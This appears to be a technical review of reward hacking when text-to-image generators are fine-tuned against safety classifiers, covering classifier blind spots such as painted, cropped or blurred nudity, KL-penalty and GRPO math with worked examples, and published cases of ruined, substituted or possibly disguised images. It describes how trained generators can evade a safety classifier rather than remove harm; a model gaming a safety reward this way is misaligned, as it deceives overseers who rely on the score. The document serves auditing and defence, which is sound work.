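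Safety classifiers sometimes flag artistic images, so a developer can't assume that a painted style lowers the score. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) treats all artistic nudity as safe and examines how often three classifiers flag it. Their false-alarm rates differed significantly on one set of contemporary artworks that had already been censored. The paper suggests that differences in training data, and possibly in labeling rules, explain this. *Advancing Content Moderation* (2024) tests nudity detection separately on photographs, cartoons and sketches, which is more useful here than a single combined score.

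To see what a change of presentation would be worth in training, a developer can compare three versions of a picture: the harmful original $x$, a disguised version $x_d$ in which people still recognise the harm, and a clean version $x_c$ with the harm removed. If $s$ is the classifier's harm score, the ratio

$$\frac{s(x) - s(x_d)}{s(x) - s(x_c)}$$

is the share of the reward for removing the harm that the generator could get by disguising it. Suppose the original scores 0.9, a painted version 0.3 and a clean version 0.1. The ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.8, or 75 percent, so disguise earns three quarters as much as removal. A ratio near zero would be reassuring. The ratio means little if the classifier barely separates the original from the clean version, but that would already be a reason not to use it.

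Image-editing models can make safe versions of unsafe images. *SafetyPairs* (Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues, 2025) used one to change only the harmful detail in a picture, producing 1,510 pairs of nearly identical images, one safe and one unsafe. An automated check rejected 72 percent of the edits, and people then rejected 23 percent of the rest, so an audit that skipped these checks would rely mostly on failed edits.

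A classifier can pass a random-noise test and still be very easy to exploit, so random noise is not a good substitute for realistic changes in presentation. *UnsafeBench* added a little random noise to images that the five purpose-built classifiers had already classified correctly, and they still got at least 99.9 percent right. Noise of the same maximum size, computed with one standard method to mislead each classifier, made them wrong on at least 99.7 percent of the images.

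### Why these images get through

Researchers have measured some of these failures, but most of the explanations are inferences.

Stylization has the best-supported explanation, which is that many classifiers learned mainly from photographs. *LAION-5B* (2022), which presents a huge dataset of web images, describes the training data for one classifier of sexual content. Of about 274,000 unsafe training images, 28,134 were in the class for explicit drawings. Qu and colleagues found that accuracy fell on painted images, and MultiHeaded's better score on generated images also fits this explanation. But LLaVA, a general-purpose model not built for generated images, also did better on them, so the training data is probably only part of the cause.

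A classifier may also rely on texture. If it detects nudity partly from the look of photographed skin, brush strokes would remove that cue while leaving the body obvious to a person. This is plausible, but the oil-painting experiment did not separate texture from the other differences between photographs and paintings.

The same inference applies to blur, which removes texture and sharp edges, although *UnsafeBench* does not measure its effect. Resizing could make the problem worse, because many classifiers shrink images to a fixed size before analysing them. An audit should focus on blur that leaves the content recognisable to people, such as the medium blur in the study by Das and colleagues.

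Resizing may also explain the drop in accuracy on grids. If a classifier shrinks its input to 224 pixels across, each picture in a 4 by 4 grid is only 56 pixels wide. Qu and colleagues measured the drop but did not test whether lost resolution caused it.

A body-part detector can miss cropped scenes because its labels cover only exposed anatomy. The benchmarks discussed here don't measure how often this happens in generated images. A whole-image classifier might do better on cropped scenes because it can use the faces, poses and setting.

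The closest measurement of how classifiers handle abstraction concerns hateful symbols hidden in ordinary scenes. Qu and colleagues traced classifiers' failure to detect these symbols to image encoders that focus on surface detail and overlook the larger pattern. The same weakness might let through gore that a generator has reduced to coloured shapes, but that is a guess.

The misses on violent images in *Adversarial Nibbler* are also unexplained. Quaye and colleagues suggest that the images might be unlike the classifiers' training examples, or harmful in ways too subtle for the classifiers to identify, but they did not test either idea.

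Cut-offs can add to the misses however the content is presented, because an unsafe image that scores just below the cut-off isn't flagged. Qu and colleagues found that four classifiers tended to be less confident about generated images than about real ones, which suggests that more of the generated images lie close to the cut-off. The right cut-off can also vary between collections. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), for example, uses benchmark-specific cut-offs to turn a risk score into a verdict.

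Moving the cut-off doesn't solve everything. Helbling and colleagues found that, whatever the cut-off, several models did worse on their edited pairs than on an ordinary image-safety dataset. Using the raw score as the reward avoids the jump at the cut-off, but doesn't help if the harmful image gets a low score.

### Do newer guard models still have these weaknesses?

Much recent work uses guard models, which are usually vision-language models that judge an image against a written policy. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, compare several on the *UnsafeBench* images. These are the F1 scores:

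| Guard model | Sexual | Violence | Nine categories overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.446 | 0.132 | 0.227 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 0.512 | 0.500 | 0.436 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 0.729 | 0.575 | 0.473 |
| SafeGuard-VL | 0.890 | 0.705 | 0.722 |

Of the four models, only SafeGuard-VL, Piao and colleagues' own, beats Stable Diffusion's old filter on sexual images. The filter scored 0.785 on that category, over real and generated images together. So a newer, more general guard model is not necessarily a better reward for a narrow policy. All four models do worse on violence than on nudity, though QwenGuard does only slightly worse.

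A guard model's score on the benchmark released with it can be very misleading. QwenGuard-7B scored 84.6 on its own benchmark, roughly twice its score on *UnsafeBench*. Xu and colleagues' model, SafeVision, reached 91.3 percent accuracy on their benchmark but 71.4 percent on *UnsafeBench*. Of the 2,863 images in Xu and colleagues' benchmark, 2,213 are AI-generated. On that benchmark, GPT-4o scored only 75.8 percent, LlavaGuard 54.5 percent and Llama Guard 3 47.5 percent.

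Small harmful details are especially easy for classifiers to miss. Helbling and colleagues gave eight general vision-language models a policy and asked whether each image in their pairs broke it. Recall ranged from 20.9 to 64.2 percent, with GPT-4o at 39.2 percent. By far the most common error was calling both images in a pair safe. A reward model that makes this error would not reward the generator for removing the harmful detail, because it already classifies the harmful version as safe.

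LLaVA 1.5 made more errors when its image encoder produced similar vectors for the two pictures, and the language part of the model may then receive too little information to tell them apart. This association was measured in only one older model. GPT-4o, released in 2024, is also far behind the best models of late 2026, which may do much better on these pairs.

With a vision-language model, the wording of the safety policy is part of the reward, so an audit has to use the exact wording that training will use. GPT-4V's overall F1 on *UnsafeBench* was 0.61 when the model was asked only whether an image was safe, and 0.68 or 0.71 when the question included the definition of the harm. Checking 1,000 images took about 50 minutes and cost about $20, so GPT-4V would have been an expensive reward for a long training run.

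Newer models also have trouble when the policy changes. Piao and colleagues labeled a small set of edited image pairs under five policies, ranging from one that allows everything to one that forbids kissing. No model averaged above 0.5 across the five. Llama Guard got a perfect score under the policy that allows everything and zero under three of the other four, which suggests it called almost every image safe. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) used 2,000 test cases and 28 policies, and also found existing guard models brittle when the policy changes.

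*Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) reports that simple image transformations still break modern moderation systems. The newest guard models may also still do worse on generated images than on real ones. Piao and colleagues do not report separate scores for the two, so a developer who wants to use one of these models as a reward would have to measure the difference.

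## Why training moves towards the images a classifier misses

An audit shows which harmful images a classifier passes, but not what share of the fine-tuned model's output they will make up. That share also depends on how often the base model makes such images and how strongly training pushes for a better score. A short calculation gives the share if training reaches the best possible solution, but real training methods fall short of it, sometimes in ways that make gaming more likely.

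### The best solution with no constraint

Suppose training could set the probability of every possible image separately, and only the average reward counted. If an image with less than the maximum reward has any probability, moving that probability to the highest-scoring image raises the average. The average stops rising only when the highest-scoring image has all the probability:

$$p^*(x) = \delta(x - x^*), \qquad x^* = \arg\max_x r(x).$$

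Here $\delta$ is the Dirac delta, a distribution concentrated on a single point. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) proves this as a lemma and calls it the inevitability of reward hacking. The proof assumes nothing about the training method or what the reward measures.

Most safety classifiers score only the image, so the same image earns the highest reward for every prompt. Without other constraints, the optimal generator returns that image whatever the user asks for. The lemma doesn't show whether the image is harmful. It could be a clothed figure, a grey smear, or a disguised nude that happens to get the classifier's lowest harm score.

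If several images tie for the highest reward, any split of the probability among them is optimal. Jena and colleagues allow for ties but assume that the reward isn't flat at its maximum. Rewards based on safety detectors often are flat there. NudeNet detects nothing in an enormous number of images, and a reward based on counting its detections gives them all the same score, so a clothed figure and a nude that NudeNet misses are equally good solutions.

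### The best solution with a KL penalty

Developers often add a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving its output away from the base model's. For one prompt, training then tries to maximise

$$\sum_x p(x)\,r(x) \;-\; \beta \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{base}}(x)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two models have the same output distribution, and it grows as the fine-tuned model concentrates on images that the base model rarely makes. The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

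To find the best distribution, take the derivative with respect to the probability of one image and set it to zero. A constant $\lambda$ keeps the probabilities adding up to 1:

$$r(x) - \beta\left(\log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{base}}(x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Solving for $p(x)$ gives

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the total 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) goes through this derivation and describes the result as tilting the base model exponentially by the reward. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, derive the same formula for image generators. They also show that the Dirac delta returns as $\beta$ approaches zero, if one image has the highest reward and the base model can produce it.

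Comparing two images $a$ and $b$ removes $Z$:

$$\frac{p^*(a)}{p^*(b)} = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(a)}{p_{\text{base}}(b)}\; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}.$$

So the relative probability of a disguised image and a clean one depends only on how often the base model makes each and on the difference between their rewards divided by $\beta$.

### A worked example

In this invented example, the base model responds to an unsafe prompt with 80 percent photographic nudes, 8 percent painted nudes, 6 percent cropped but explicit images, and 6 percent clothed figures. People would judge the first three kinds harmful. The reward is minus the classifier's score, so a lower score gives a higher reward.

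At $\beta = 0.2$, photographic nudes get a weight of $0.80 \times e^{-0.95/0.2}$, or about 0.007. The weights for the other three kinds are 0.018, 0.036 and 0.054. Dividing each weight by the total of all four, 0.115, gives the new shares.

| | Photographic nudes | Painted nudes | Cropped but explicit | Clothed figures | All harmful images | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier score | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.02 | | |
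| Base model | 80% | 8% | 6% | 6% | 94% | 0.79 |
| β = 1 | 64% | 12% | 11% | 12% | 88% | 0.66 |
| β = 0.2 | 6% | 15% | 32% | 47% | 53% | 0.14 |
| β = 0.05 | 0% | 0.4% | 17% | 83% | 17% | 0.03 |

At $\beta = 0.2$ the mean score has fallen from 0.79 to 0.14, but more than half of the images are still harmful. The share of cropped explicit images has risen from 6 to 32 percent, even though the classifier scores them as worse than clothed figures. A disguise can spread without getting the best score, as long as it scores much better than the images it replaces.

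By the definition used here, this run partly gamed the classifier. With a cut-off of 0.5, the flagged share falls by 74 points but the harmful share falls by only 41, so a little over half of the apparent improvement is real. The evasion rate falls from 70 to 50 percent because the classifier passed so few clean images from the base model, but disguised images rise from 14 to 47 percent of the output.

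More optimization helps in this example. At $\beta = 0.05$, only about 17 percent of the images are harmful, because dividing by a smaller $\beta$ magnifies the gap of 0.08 between the cropped images and the clothed figures. Training multiplies the ratio of clothed figures to cropped images by 1.5 at $\beta = 0.2$ and by 5 at $\beta = 0.05$. Reducing the cropped images to one for every hundred clothed figures would require a $\beta$ of about 0.017.

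A weaker penalty adds the risk of destruction. Suppose the base model also produces a grey smear once in a million images, and the classifier gives it a perfect score of 0. At $\beta = 0.05$, the smear makes up only about one image in 50,000. Below a $\beta$ of about 0.002, it becomes more common than the clothed figures. The penalty therefore suppresses destruction, which the base model almost never produces, much better than a disguise that the base model produces fairly often.

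### When a disguise scores as well as a clean image

More optimization helps only because of that gap of 0.08. If the classifier also gave the cropped images 0.02, the exponential would equal 1 and the two kinds would stay in the base model's ratio for any $\beta$. The base model makes equal numbers of them, so at least half of the output would always be harmful.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) shows that lowering $\beta$ does not make a rare output more likely relative to a common one with the same reward. The experiments used language models and chemistry models, but the result follows from the formula and applies equally to images.

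A pass-or-fail reward is an extreme case because every image that passes gets the same reward. As $\beta$ shrinks, the optimum approaches the base model's output with the flagged images removed. The harmful share then approaches the base model's evasion rate, which is 70 percent in this example (14 of the 20 points that pass). People can already estimate this rate by auditing images that pass.

The classifier could also rank the two kinds of image in the wrong order. Suppose it scored the clothed figures 0.10, perhaps because of bare arms, and the cropped explicit images 0.02. The harmful share would fall from 94 to 68 percent at $\beta = 0.2$, then rise to 83 percent at $\beta = 0.05$ and approach 100 percent as the penalty disappeared. The mean scores would match those in the table, because the base model makes the two kinds equally often. A developer who watched only the score could not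 distinguish this run from the one that ended up mostly safe.

### Policy gradients and what the model happens to sample

Some training methods are designed to reach the tilted distribution directly. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) gives Adjoint Matching as an example, and notes that some other methods work well in practice despite using a biased estimate of the gradient. For those methods, the calculation indicates the direction of training, but the actual shares could be quite different.

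The penalty is usually an approximation too. Jena and colleagues point out that diffusion models have no exact expression for the KL divergence between finished images, so training penalises differences at each denoising step instead. The sum of these differences is an upper bound on the divergence that the formula assumes.

A bigger departure comes from sampling, because early in training a policy gradient has only the base model's images to reinforce. If the model in the worked example makes a group of eight images, the chances for the best-scoring one are:

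| Best-scoring image in the group | Chance |
|---|---|
| Clothed figure | 39% |
| Cropped but explicit image | 25% |
| Painted nude | 19% |
| Photographic nude (all eight are) | 17% |

At the start of training, a disguised nude is the best image in 44 percent of groups, slightly more often than a clothed figure. If the base model made a clothed figure only once in a thousand images, fewer than one group in a hundred would contain one. Training could then reinforce disguised nudes for a long time before a clothed figure appeared.

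The KL penalty doesn't fully correct this, because it also acts only on sampled images. Liu and colleagues explain in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* that once a kind of image stops appearing, neither the reward nor the penalty gives the model any signal about it.

Policy gradients also favour whatever is already common. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a very simple model that chooses among a fixed list of outcomes, with no KL penalty. If $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$, and $a_i$ is the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average, gradient ascent changes the odds between two outcomes at the rate

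$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j.$$

Two outcomes with equal rewards have equal $a$, so this rule gives the more common one a larger push. If a disguise starts out more common than a clean image with the same reward, its lead therefore grows, whereas the KL optimum would keep their ratio unchanged.

If a disguise is common enough, training can at first favour it over an image with a better score. Suppose the base model made 12 percent painted nudes and 76 percent photographic ones, with everything else unchanged. The initial push would be 0.056 for painted nudes and 0.045 for clothed figures. As painted nudes became more common, the average reward would approach theirs and their advantage would shrink. Exact gradient ascent should therefore eventually turn towards the clothed figures, though a real run could easily end before then.

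Sinha and colleagues also tested GRPO on a small grid with four equally good solutions. GRPO put most of the probability on one of them, even with an extra term that encouraged exploration. The grid is far simpler than an image generator, so the result supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

### Scoring images relative to their group

GRPO adds another problem because it scores images only against others in their group. In a group of seven photographic nudes and one painted nude, the painted nude gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a clothed figure would get in its place.

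The classifier scored the painted nude 0.30 and the clothed figure 0.02, but dividing by the group's standard deviation removed that difference when the images were in separate groups. When both are in one group with six photographic nudes, the clothed figure gets more credit (+2.10 against +1.30), but training still reinforces the painted nude.

Without the division, the lone painted nude would get +0.57 and the lone clothed figure +0.81. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) suggests dropping the division, on the grounds that it gives a biased estimate of the true advantage and can greatly overstate it.

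Because of the same division, the least-detected of several photographic nudes can receive about as large an advantage as a clean image would, even if it differs from the others only in lighting. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls this an "illusory advantage" and argues that reward models often give similar images nearly identical scores, and that magnifying the small differences between those scores leads to reward hacking.

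This magnification can be useful. Late in training, when most photographic nudes are gone, a group might contain four cropped explicit images and four clothed figures. The gap of 0.08 then becomes an advantage of +1 for each clothed figure and −1 for each cropped image, so training strongly favours removing the explicit content. This works if the classifier reliably separates the two kinds of image, but if the gap is mostly noise, training magnifies that noise.

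### Following the classifier's own gradient

Direct methods such as DRaFT don't rely on the model producing a disguised image by chance. For example, in an experiment unrelated to safety, Clark and colleagues prompted a generator for a bear, a dog or a mouse, and rewarded it when a standard image classifier labelled the picture a cat. The fine-tuned generator added cat-like textures but left the animals' shapes mostly unchanged. A person would still recognise the original animal, but the classifier's output had moved towards "cat".

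That is close to evasion, with "cat" as the target label instead of "safe". Clark and colleagues attribute the result to the classifier's reliance on texture, which makes it more plausible that a nudity detector could be vulnerable in the same way. However, they show only example pictures, with no success rate, and they explicitly rewarded the wrong label. With a safety reward, the generator could also earn the "safe" label correctly, by drawing clothes.

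Policy gradients can find such patterns too. *ReDiF* (Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee, 2025) notes that policy gradients and the direct method estimate the same gradient on average if they use the same random sampling process. The direct method follows the scoring network's gradient exactly for every image, while a policy gradient follows it only on average, with noise from sampling, and each of its updates is limited in size. Tighkhorshid and colleagues expect these differences to make policy gradients harder to mislead, but not immune.

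They compared the approaches while training a generator to match a slower model's pictures in fewer steps. Both used the same rewards and training budget, and lower FID is better:

| Reward and test | Policy gradient | Direct gradient |
|---|---|---|
| One image encoder, ImageNet | 18.84 | 21.72 |
| Four image encoders, ImageNet | 18.60 | 19.76 |
| One image encoder, COCO | 27.42 | 31.82 |
| Four image encoders, COCO | 26.36 | 29.56 |

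The policy gradient did better every time, but on ImageNet the variation between runs could account for much of the gap. The COCO differences are clearer. The direct method also used a deterministic sampler and computed gradients through only some of the steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of gradient. FID measures image quality, which is at best indirect evidence about gaming. With the policy gradient, the reward kept rising after image quality had stopped improving, and artifacts appeared if training continued.

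Tighkhorshid and colleagues also describe drift that affects both approaches. Some changes to an image don't affect the scoring network's output, so the reward neither reinforces nor corrects them. Once other changes stop improving the reward, the generator can drift in these directions. With a safety classifier, this could visibly damage the picture without changing its score.

### Changes that spread to other prompts

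The formula treats each prompt separately, but a real generator uses the same weights for all of them. Clark and colleagues trained a generator on 45 animal names, and the style it learned carried over well to other subjects. In a larger run, the model sometimes made detailed pictures even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

A style that hides nudity from the classifier could spread in the same way. If training reinforced painted nudes on a few unsafe prompts, the model might start producing paintings when users asked for photographs of harmless subjects. This would damage the model, but it would also give testers an obvious sign of gaming that they could check without viewing unsafe images. This prediction is an inference from how style rewards generalise, and learning to draw clothes could spread to other prompts just as well.

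### Inevitable, or the fault of the reward?

Clark and colleagues wrote that reward hacking "points to deficiencies in existing rewards". Jena and colleagues quoted that sentence and disagreed. They said their lemma proves that hacking follows from maximising expected reward, however good the reward is.

Jena and colleagues have a strong case if hacking means a loss of variety, which is how they use the term. Clark and colleagues had tried to prevent collapse by randomly switching off parts of the reward network during training, but the images collapsed even with 95 percent switched off. The lemma still applies because averaging over random switches produces another fixed reward, which has its own best image.

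Evasion happens only when the classifier scores disguised harm as less harmful than people do, so the lemma doesn't show that evasion is inevitable. Suppose the classifier in the worked example gave 0.95 to all three kinds of harmful image, as people would. At $\beta = 0.2$, 13 percent of the output would be harmful instead of 53 percent, and disguised images would fall from 14 percent to about 2 percent. At $\beta = 0.05$, almost nothing harmful would remain. With no penalty, the generator might collapse to a single picture, but that picture would be safe.

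Destroying the image is a different problem, because even a perfect harm classifier would give static the top safety score. The reward is incomplete because it measures harm but not whether the image is useful.

Other work attributes more of the problem to the reward. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined rewards for beauty, human preference and matching the prompt. Training on each produced unrealistic artifacts that scored highly, and adding a reward that penalised artifacts reduced the problem. Changing the reward in this way should not have helped if maximising expected reward were the whole explanation.

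Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, blame training that pushes every prompt towards the same target reward, even though acceptable images for some prompts can't score that high. They also blame weak reward models, which predict human preferences poorly.

The argument about a shared target is not convincing as stated. The target in the analysed loss is a constant, and subtracting the reward from a constant gives the same gradient whatever the constant is. That leaves the more ordinary point that training doesn't stop when a prompt runs out of acceptable improvements.

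The argument about weak reward models is plausible, but the paper's results limit it. The four reward models tested predicted human preferences with 60 to 88 percent accuracy. Training against the most accurate one still produced pronounced edge artifacts and oversaturated colours when it went too far. A better reward model may delay reward hacking or make it milder without preventing it.

Their definition of a hacked image is also too narrow for safety work, because it requires the image to score higher than any acceptable image for that prompt. The cropped explicit images in the worked example never score that high, yet they grow from 6 to 32 percent of the output. To predict evasion, a developer needs to know how close a disguised image's score is to a clean image's, how common disguised images already are, and how small a score gap the training method can still act on.

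## What safety-tuned image generators have been seen to do

The published evidence on gaming comes from a few papers. Most of them present a new safety method and mention its failures only in passing, so they describe ruined images fairly well but contain very little about disguised ones.

The evidence falls into three grades. A behaviour is "observed" if researchers looked at the images and described or showed the change. It is "consistent with gaming" if a measurement changed as gaming would predict, but the change could have had another cause. It is "suspected" if there is a reason to expect it, such as a known gap in the classifier, but no one has measured it in a generator fine-tuned with a safety-classifier reward.

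| Behaviour | Reward | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images lost colour and structure (Kumar and colleagues) | Penalty for matching unsafe text | Destruction | Observed |
| Images lost some quality and matched prompts less well (Han and colleagues) | NudeNet | Mild destruction | Observed, without figures |
| Nude figures became clothed (Kumar and colleagues) | Similarity to safe text | Removal | Observed in examples |
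| People in swimsuits became swimsuits laid flat (Clark and colleagues) | Unnamed classifier | Removal or substitution | Observed for one prompt |
| A reward network missed slightly more unsafe images after training (Han and Lee) | Network imitating two classifiers | Evasion | Consistent with gaming |
| Two detectors ranked two models in opposite orders (Kumar and colleagues) | Similarity to text | Evasion | Consistent with gaming, but weak |
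| Stylized or cropped images hide nudity from the classifier | Any safety classifier | Evasion | Suspected |

### Images ruined by a penalty on unsafe text

Kumar and colleagues produced the best-documented ruined images while testing alternatives to their own reward. Their method, SafeDiffusion-R1 (May 2026), fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 1.4 with GRPO on about 1,900 prompts for nudity and 7,100 ordinary prompts. The reward uses HPSv2, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices between images. HPSv2 turns each image and text into a vector, which the method scales to length 1.

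Before training, they average the vectors of five safe phrases, such as "a wholesome, PG-rated photo", and of three unsafe ones, such as "pornographic material". The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a safety direction $v$. If a prompt's vector $z_T$ points away from $v$, training adds half of $v$ to it before comparing it with the image's vector $z_I$:

$$r = z_I \cdot \frac{z_T + 0.5\,v}{\lVert z_T + 0.5\,v \rVert}.$$

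This is the steering reward. The generator still receives the original prompt, and only the reward uses the shifted one. The denominator is the same for every image from one prompt, and GRPO compares only those images, so their ranking depends on $z_I \cdot z_T + 0.5\, z_I \cdot v$. An image scores well if it matches the prompt and is closer to the safe phrases than to the unsafe ones.

Kumar and colleagues compared this reward with several simpler ones:

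| Reward | Mean unsafe score | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.99 | 90.91 | 27.07 |
| Match ordinary prompts, avoid unsafe ones | 0.246 | 99.59 | 28.76 |
| The same, with an added penalty from LLaVA | 0.151 | 103.40 | 28.44 |
| Avoid unsafe prompts only | 0.018 | 167.49 | 23.31 |
| Steering reward | 0.002 | 98.52 | 28.74 |

The unsafe score comes from NudeNet, which was not used in any of these rewards. The run that only avoided unsafe prompts used the CLIP score multiplied by −1, which penalizes images for resembling a text and does not involve a classifier of unsafe images.

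The fine-tuned model's images were badly damaged. The paper's appendix reports that the researchers saw blurring, colour collapse and lost structure, even on harmless prompts, and concludes that the model had learned to make images that match no prompt at all. Judged by the NudeNet score alone, the run would have looked like a near-complete success.

A CLIP penalty encourages ruined images more than a nudity detector would. CLIP compares the image with the whole prompt, so if the prompt is "a nude woman reading by a window", an image of a clothed woman in the same scene still matches most of it and gets most of the penalty. A grey smear matches almost none of the prompt, so it is penalised much less. A nudity detector would give the two images about the same score. The run shows that ruined images can satisfy a safety reward, but it is a poor guide to how often a classifier's reward would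 produce them.

The run also included no ordinary prompts, which might have caused some of the damage, but another of Kumar and colleagues' results suggests that this was not the main cause. They trained a model with the steering reward on nudity prompts alone, and it scored 44.1 percent on GenEval, slightly above the original model's 42.1 percent. GenEval checks whether pictures contain the right objects, counts, colours and positions.

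Of these rewards, the LLaVA penalty is the closest to a safety classifier's output. Training subtracted a fixed amount, such as 5, whenever LLaVA judged that an image matched an unsafe description. The unsafe score fell further, but some pictures came out distorted when the penalty was applied to borderline safe images. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the penalty not being differentiable, but GRPO never differentiates the reward, so the size of the penalty seems a likelier cause. Rewards on ordinary prompts were only about 0.25 to 0.30, so a penalty of 5 would far outweigh any difference in how well the images in a group matched the prompt.

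Another variant, which used a wide range of safe phrases written by ChatGPT, scored just 10.8 on GenEval. Kumar and colleagues call this a utility collapse but don't describe the pictures, so the collapse could be destruction or substitution. Their appendix lists extra safe phrases such as "a cute animal photo" and "a delicious food photograph". If this variant used them, its reward could have favoured animals and food over whatever the prompt asked for.

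### Damage under a nudity detector's reward

The ShieldDiff method (Han et al., 2024) provides more direct evidence because its reward includes NudeNet. Each kind of exposed body part that NudeNet detects lowers the reward, and more revealing parts lower it more. The reward also includes a CLIP score to keep the picture close to the prompt.

When Han and colleagues left out the CLIP score, the model lost some image quality and followed prompts less well. They show example pictures but report no measurements, so the extent of the damage is unknown. It was probably much milder than the damage from the CLIP penalty, since they describe losing "some" quality. Han and Li also saw prompt matching decline when they trained ForceForget on its safety reward alone.

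Han and Lee measured a similar change in their steering network, which works on a frozen generator. They removed the reward for the finished image, which combines scores for attractiveness, prompt matching and final safety. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, FID rose from 15.76 to 18.43 and the CLIP score fell from 0.31 to 0.27, while the share of images flagged as unsafe rose only from 19 to 22 percent.

The steering network kept most of its safety score while its pictures got worse. This is consistent with mild destruction, in which damaging a picture raises its safety reward, but a network with no reward for image quality could also damage pictures without gaining any safety reward. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would have to check whether the damaged pictures scored as safer than intact ones from the same prompt.

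### Similar damage without a classifier

Some erasure methods produce the same kinds of image without a classifier in the reward. These methods train a generator to forget a concept by directly changing what it predicts for that concept. Among them, ESD produced the wood textures, and SalUn and Selective Amnesia produced the repeated clothed figure.

Erasing nudity can also make a model much worse at generating ordinary images. Kumar and colleagues measured FID on ordinary captions after several methods had erased nudity. The original model scored 37.35, ESD 40.73, SalUn 70.96, Scissorhands 172.88 and EraseDiff 307.70. They describe distorted pictures from Scissorhands and EraseDiff, and blurred details and unnatural textures from ESD. They were promoting a competing method, so they may have chosen unflattering examples, but FIDs of 173 and 308 leave little doubt that Scissorhands and EraseDiff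 badly damaged the model.

A tester can't conclude from blur or wood grain alone that the generator gamed a classifier. Making a model forget how to draw nude people can also damage it, because it uses the same weights to draw everything else. To find the cause, the tester can repeat the training without the classifier's reward and see whether the damage disappears.

The repeated clothed figure has an even simpler explanation. The Selective Amnesia paper describes replacing the unwanted concept with another that the user chooses. If the user chose a clothed person, the model is doing what it was trained to do. The result still counts as substitution when the prompt described a particular scene, but not as gaming.

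FID and CLIP score, the usual measurements, can miss subtler damage. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) compares them with TIFA, a test made up of detailed questions about what a picture shows. After safety training, FID and CLIP score suggested little or no loss, but TIFA showed that the models had become much worse at counts, attributes and relationships between objects. The loss coincided with a contraction in the space of prompt vectors, meaning that the models represented different prompts more similarly. Papers that report only FID and CLIP score have probably missed some damage like this.

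### Clothed people and empty swimsuits

Reward training can also work as intended. Kumar and colleagues show pictures generated from one nudity prompt at several stages of training with the steering reward. The picture is still explicit at step 50, becomes more conservative by step 200, and shows a fully clothed person at step 600. In this example the training removed the nudity, but they chose the example, and no independent rater checked a larger sample.

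The swimsuit experiment by Clark and colleagues (2023) is harder to classify. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with DRaFT, using feedback from an unnamed safety classifier. For the prompt "swimsuit", the original model mostly drew people wearing swimsuits. The fine-tuned model drew swimsuits laid flat, with nobody in them.

Taken literally, the prompt is only for a garment, and the new pictures show one. If people in swimsuits count as unsafe, the change is removal. Clark and colleagues chose the prompt because it is ambiguous, and they present the flat swimsuit as the safer reading. If the prompt were "a woman in a swimsuit at the beach", the same picture would be substitution, because the woman would be missing.

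Most policies allow pictures of people in swimsuits, so the classifier may have been raising false alarms, and the generator may have learned only to avoid triggering them. In that case, there was little harm to remove, and users who wanted a person got a worse result. The paper gives no numbers and no results for other prompts, so it's unclear whether the fine-tuned model also stopped drawing swimmers when prompted to.

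Clark and colleagues ran a related experiment with OWL-ViT, a detector that looks for whatever objects a text query names. They penalised the generator whenever the detector found people in pictures of a farmers' market. Most of the original pictures had people in the background. After training, all the pictures contained only vegetables, even though DRaFT follows the detector's gradient, which should make it easy to find images that fool the detector.

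In the cat-texture experiment, by contrast, the animals mostly kept their shapes. The prompts may explain the difference. A picture of a farmers' market can match its prompt without people, whereas a prompt for a mouse keeps pushing the model to draw a mouse. If that is right, evasion would be most likely on prompts that explicitly ask for the harmful content. Two experiments with different scoring networks are not enough to establish this.

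### When NudeNet and Q16 disagree

The most suggestive numbers on evasion are in Kumar and colleagues' safety tests. Their abstract reports 15 nudity detections and an 18.07 percent rate of inappropriate images, but these figures come from two different models. The main model had the 18.07 percent rate, with 31 nudity detections. The count of 15 comes from a variant that keeps the unsafe phrases and drops the safe ones.

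The variant is safer than the main model by NudeNet's count, but Q16 flagged 27.18 percent of the variant's images from sexual prompts, compared with 11.60 percent of the main model's. The variant might therefore be making sexual images in a form that NudeNet misses and Q16 catches.

The NudeNet counts only weakly support that idea. From 4,703 prompts, the main model had four detections of breasts or genitals, the body parts that matter most, and the variant had three. The main model's higher total, 31 detections to the variant's 15, comes mostly from feet, bellies and armpits, which account for 27 of its detections and 12 of the variant's.

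The Q16 results across all the prompt categories make hidden nudity less likely still:

| Prompt category | Original model | Main model | Variant | Variant minus main model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 60.2% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 15.6 points |
| Violence | 46.3% | 17.3% | 32.0% | 14.7 points |
| Self-harm | 47.9% | 15.9% | 36.8% | 21.0 points |
| Hate | 44.2% | 16.0% | 30.7% | 14.7 points |
| Harassment | 37.5% | 25.1% | 39.6% | 14.4 points |
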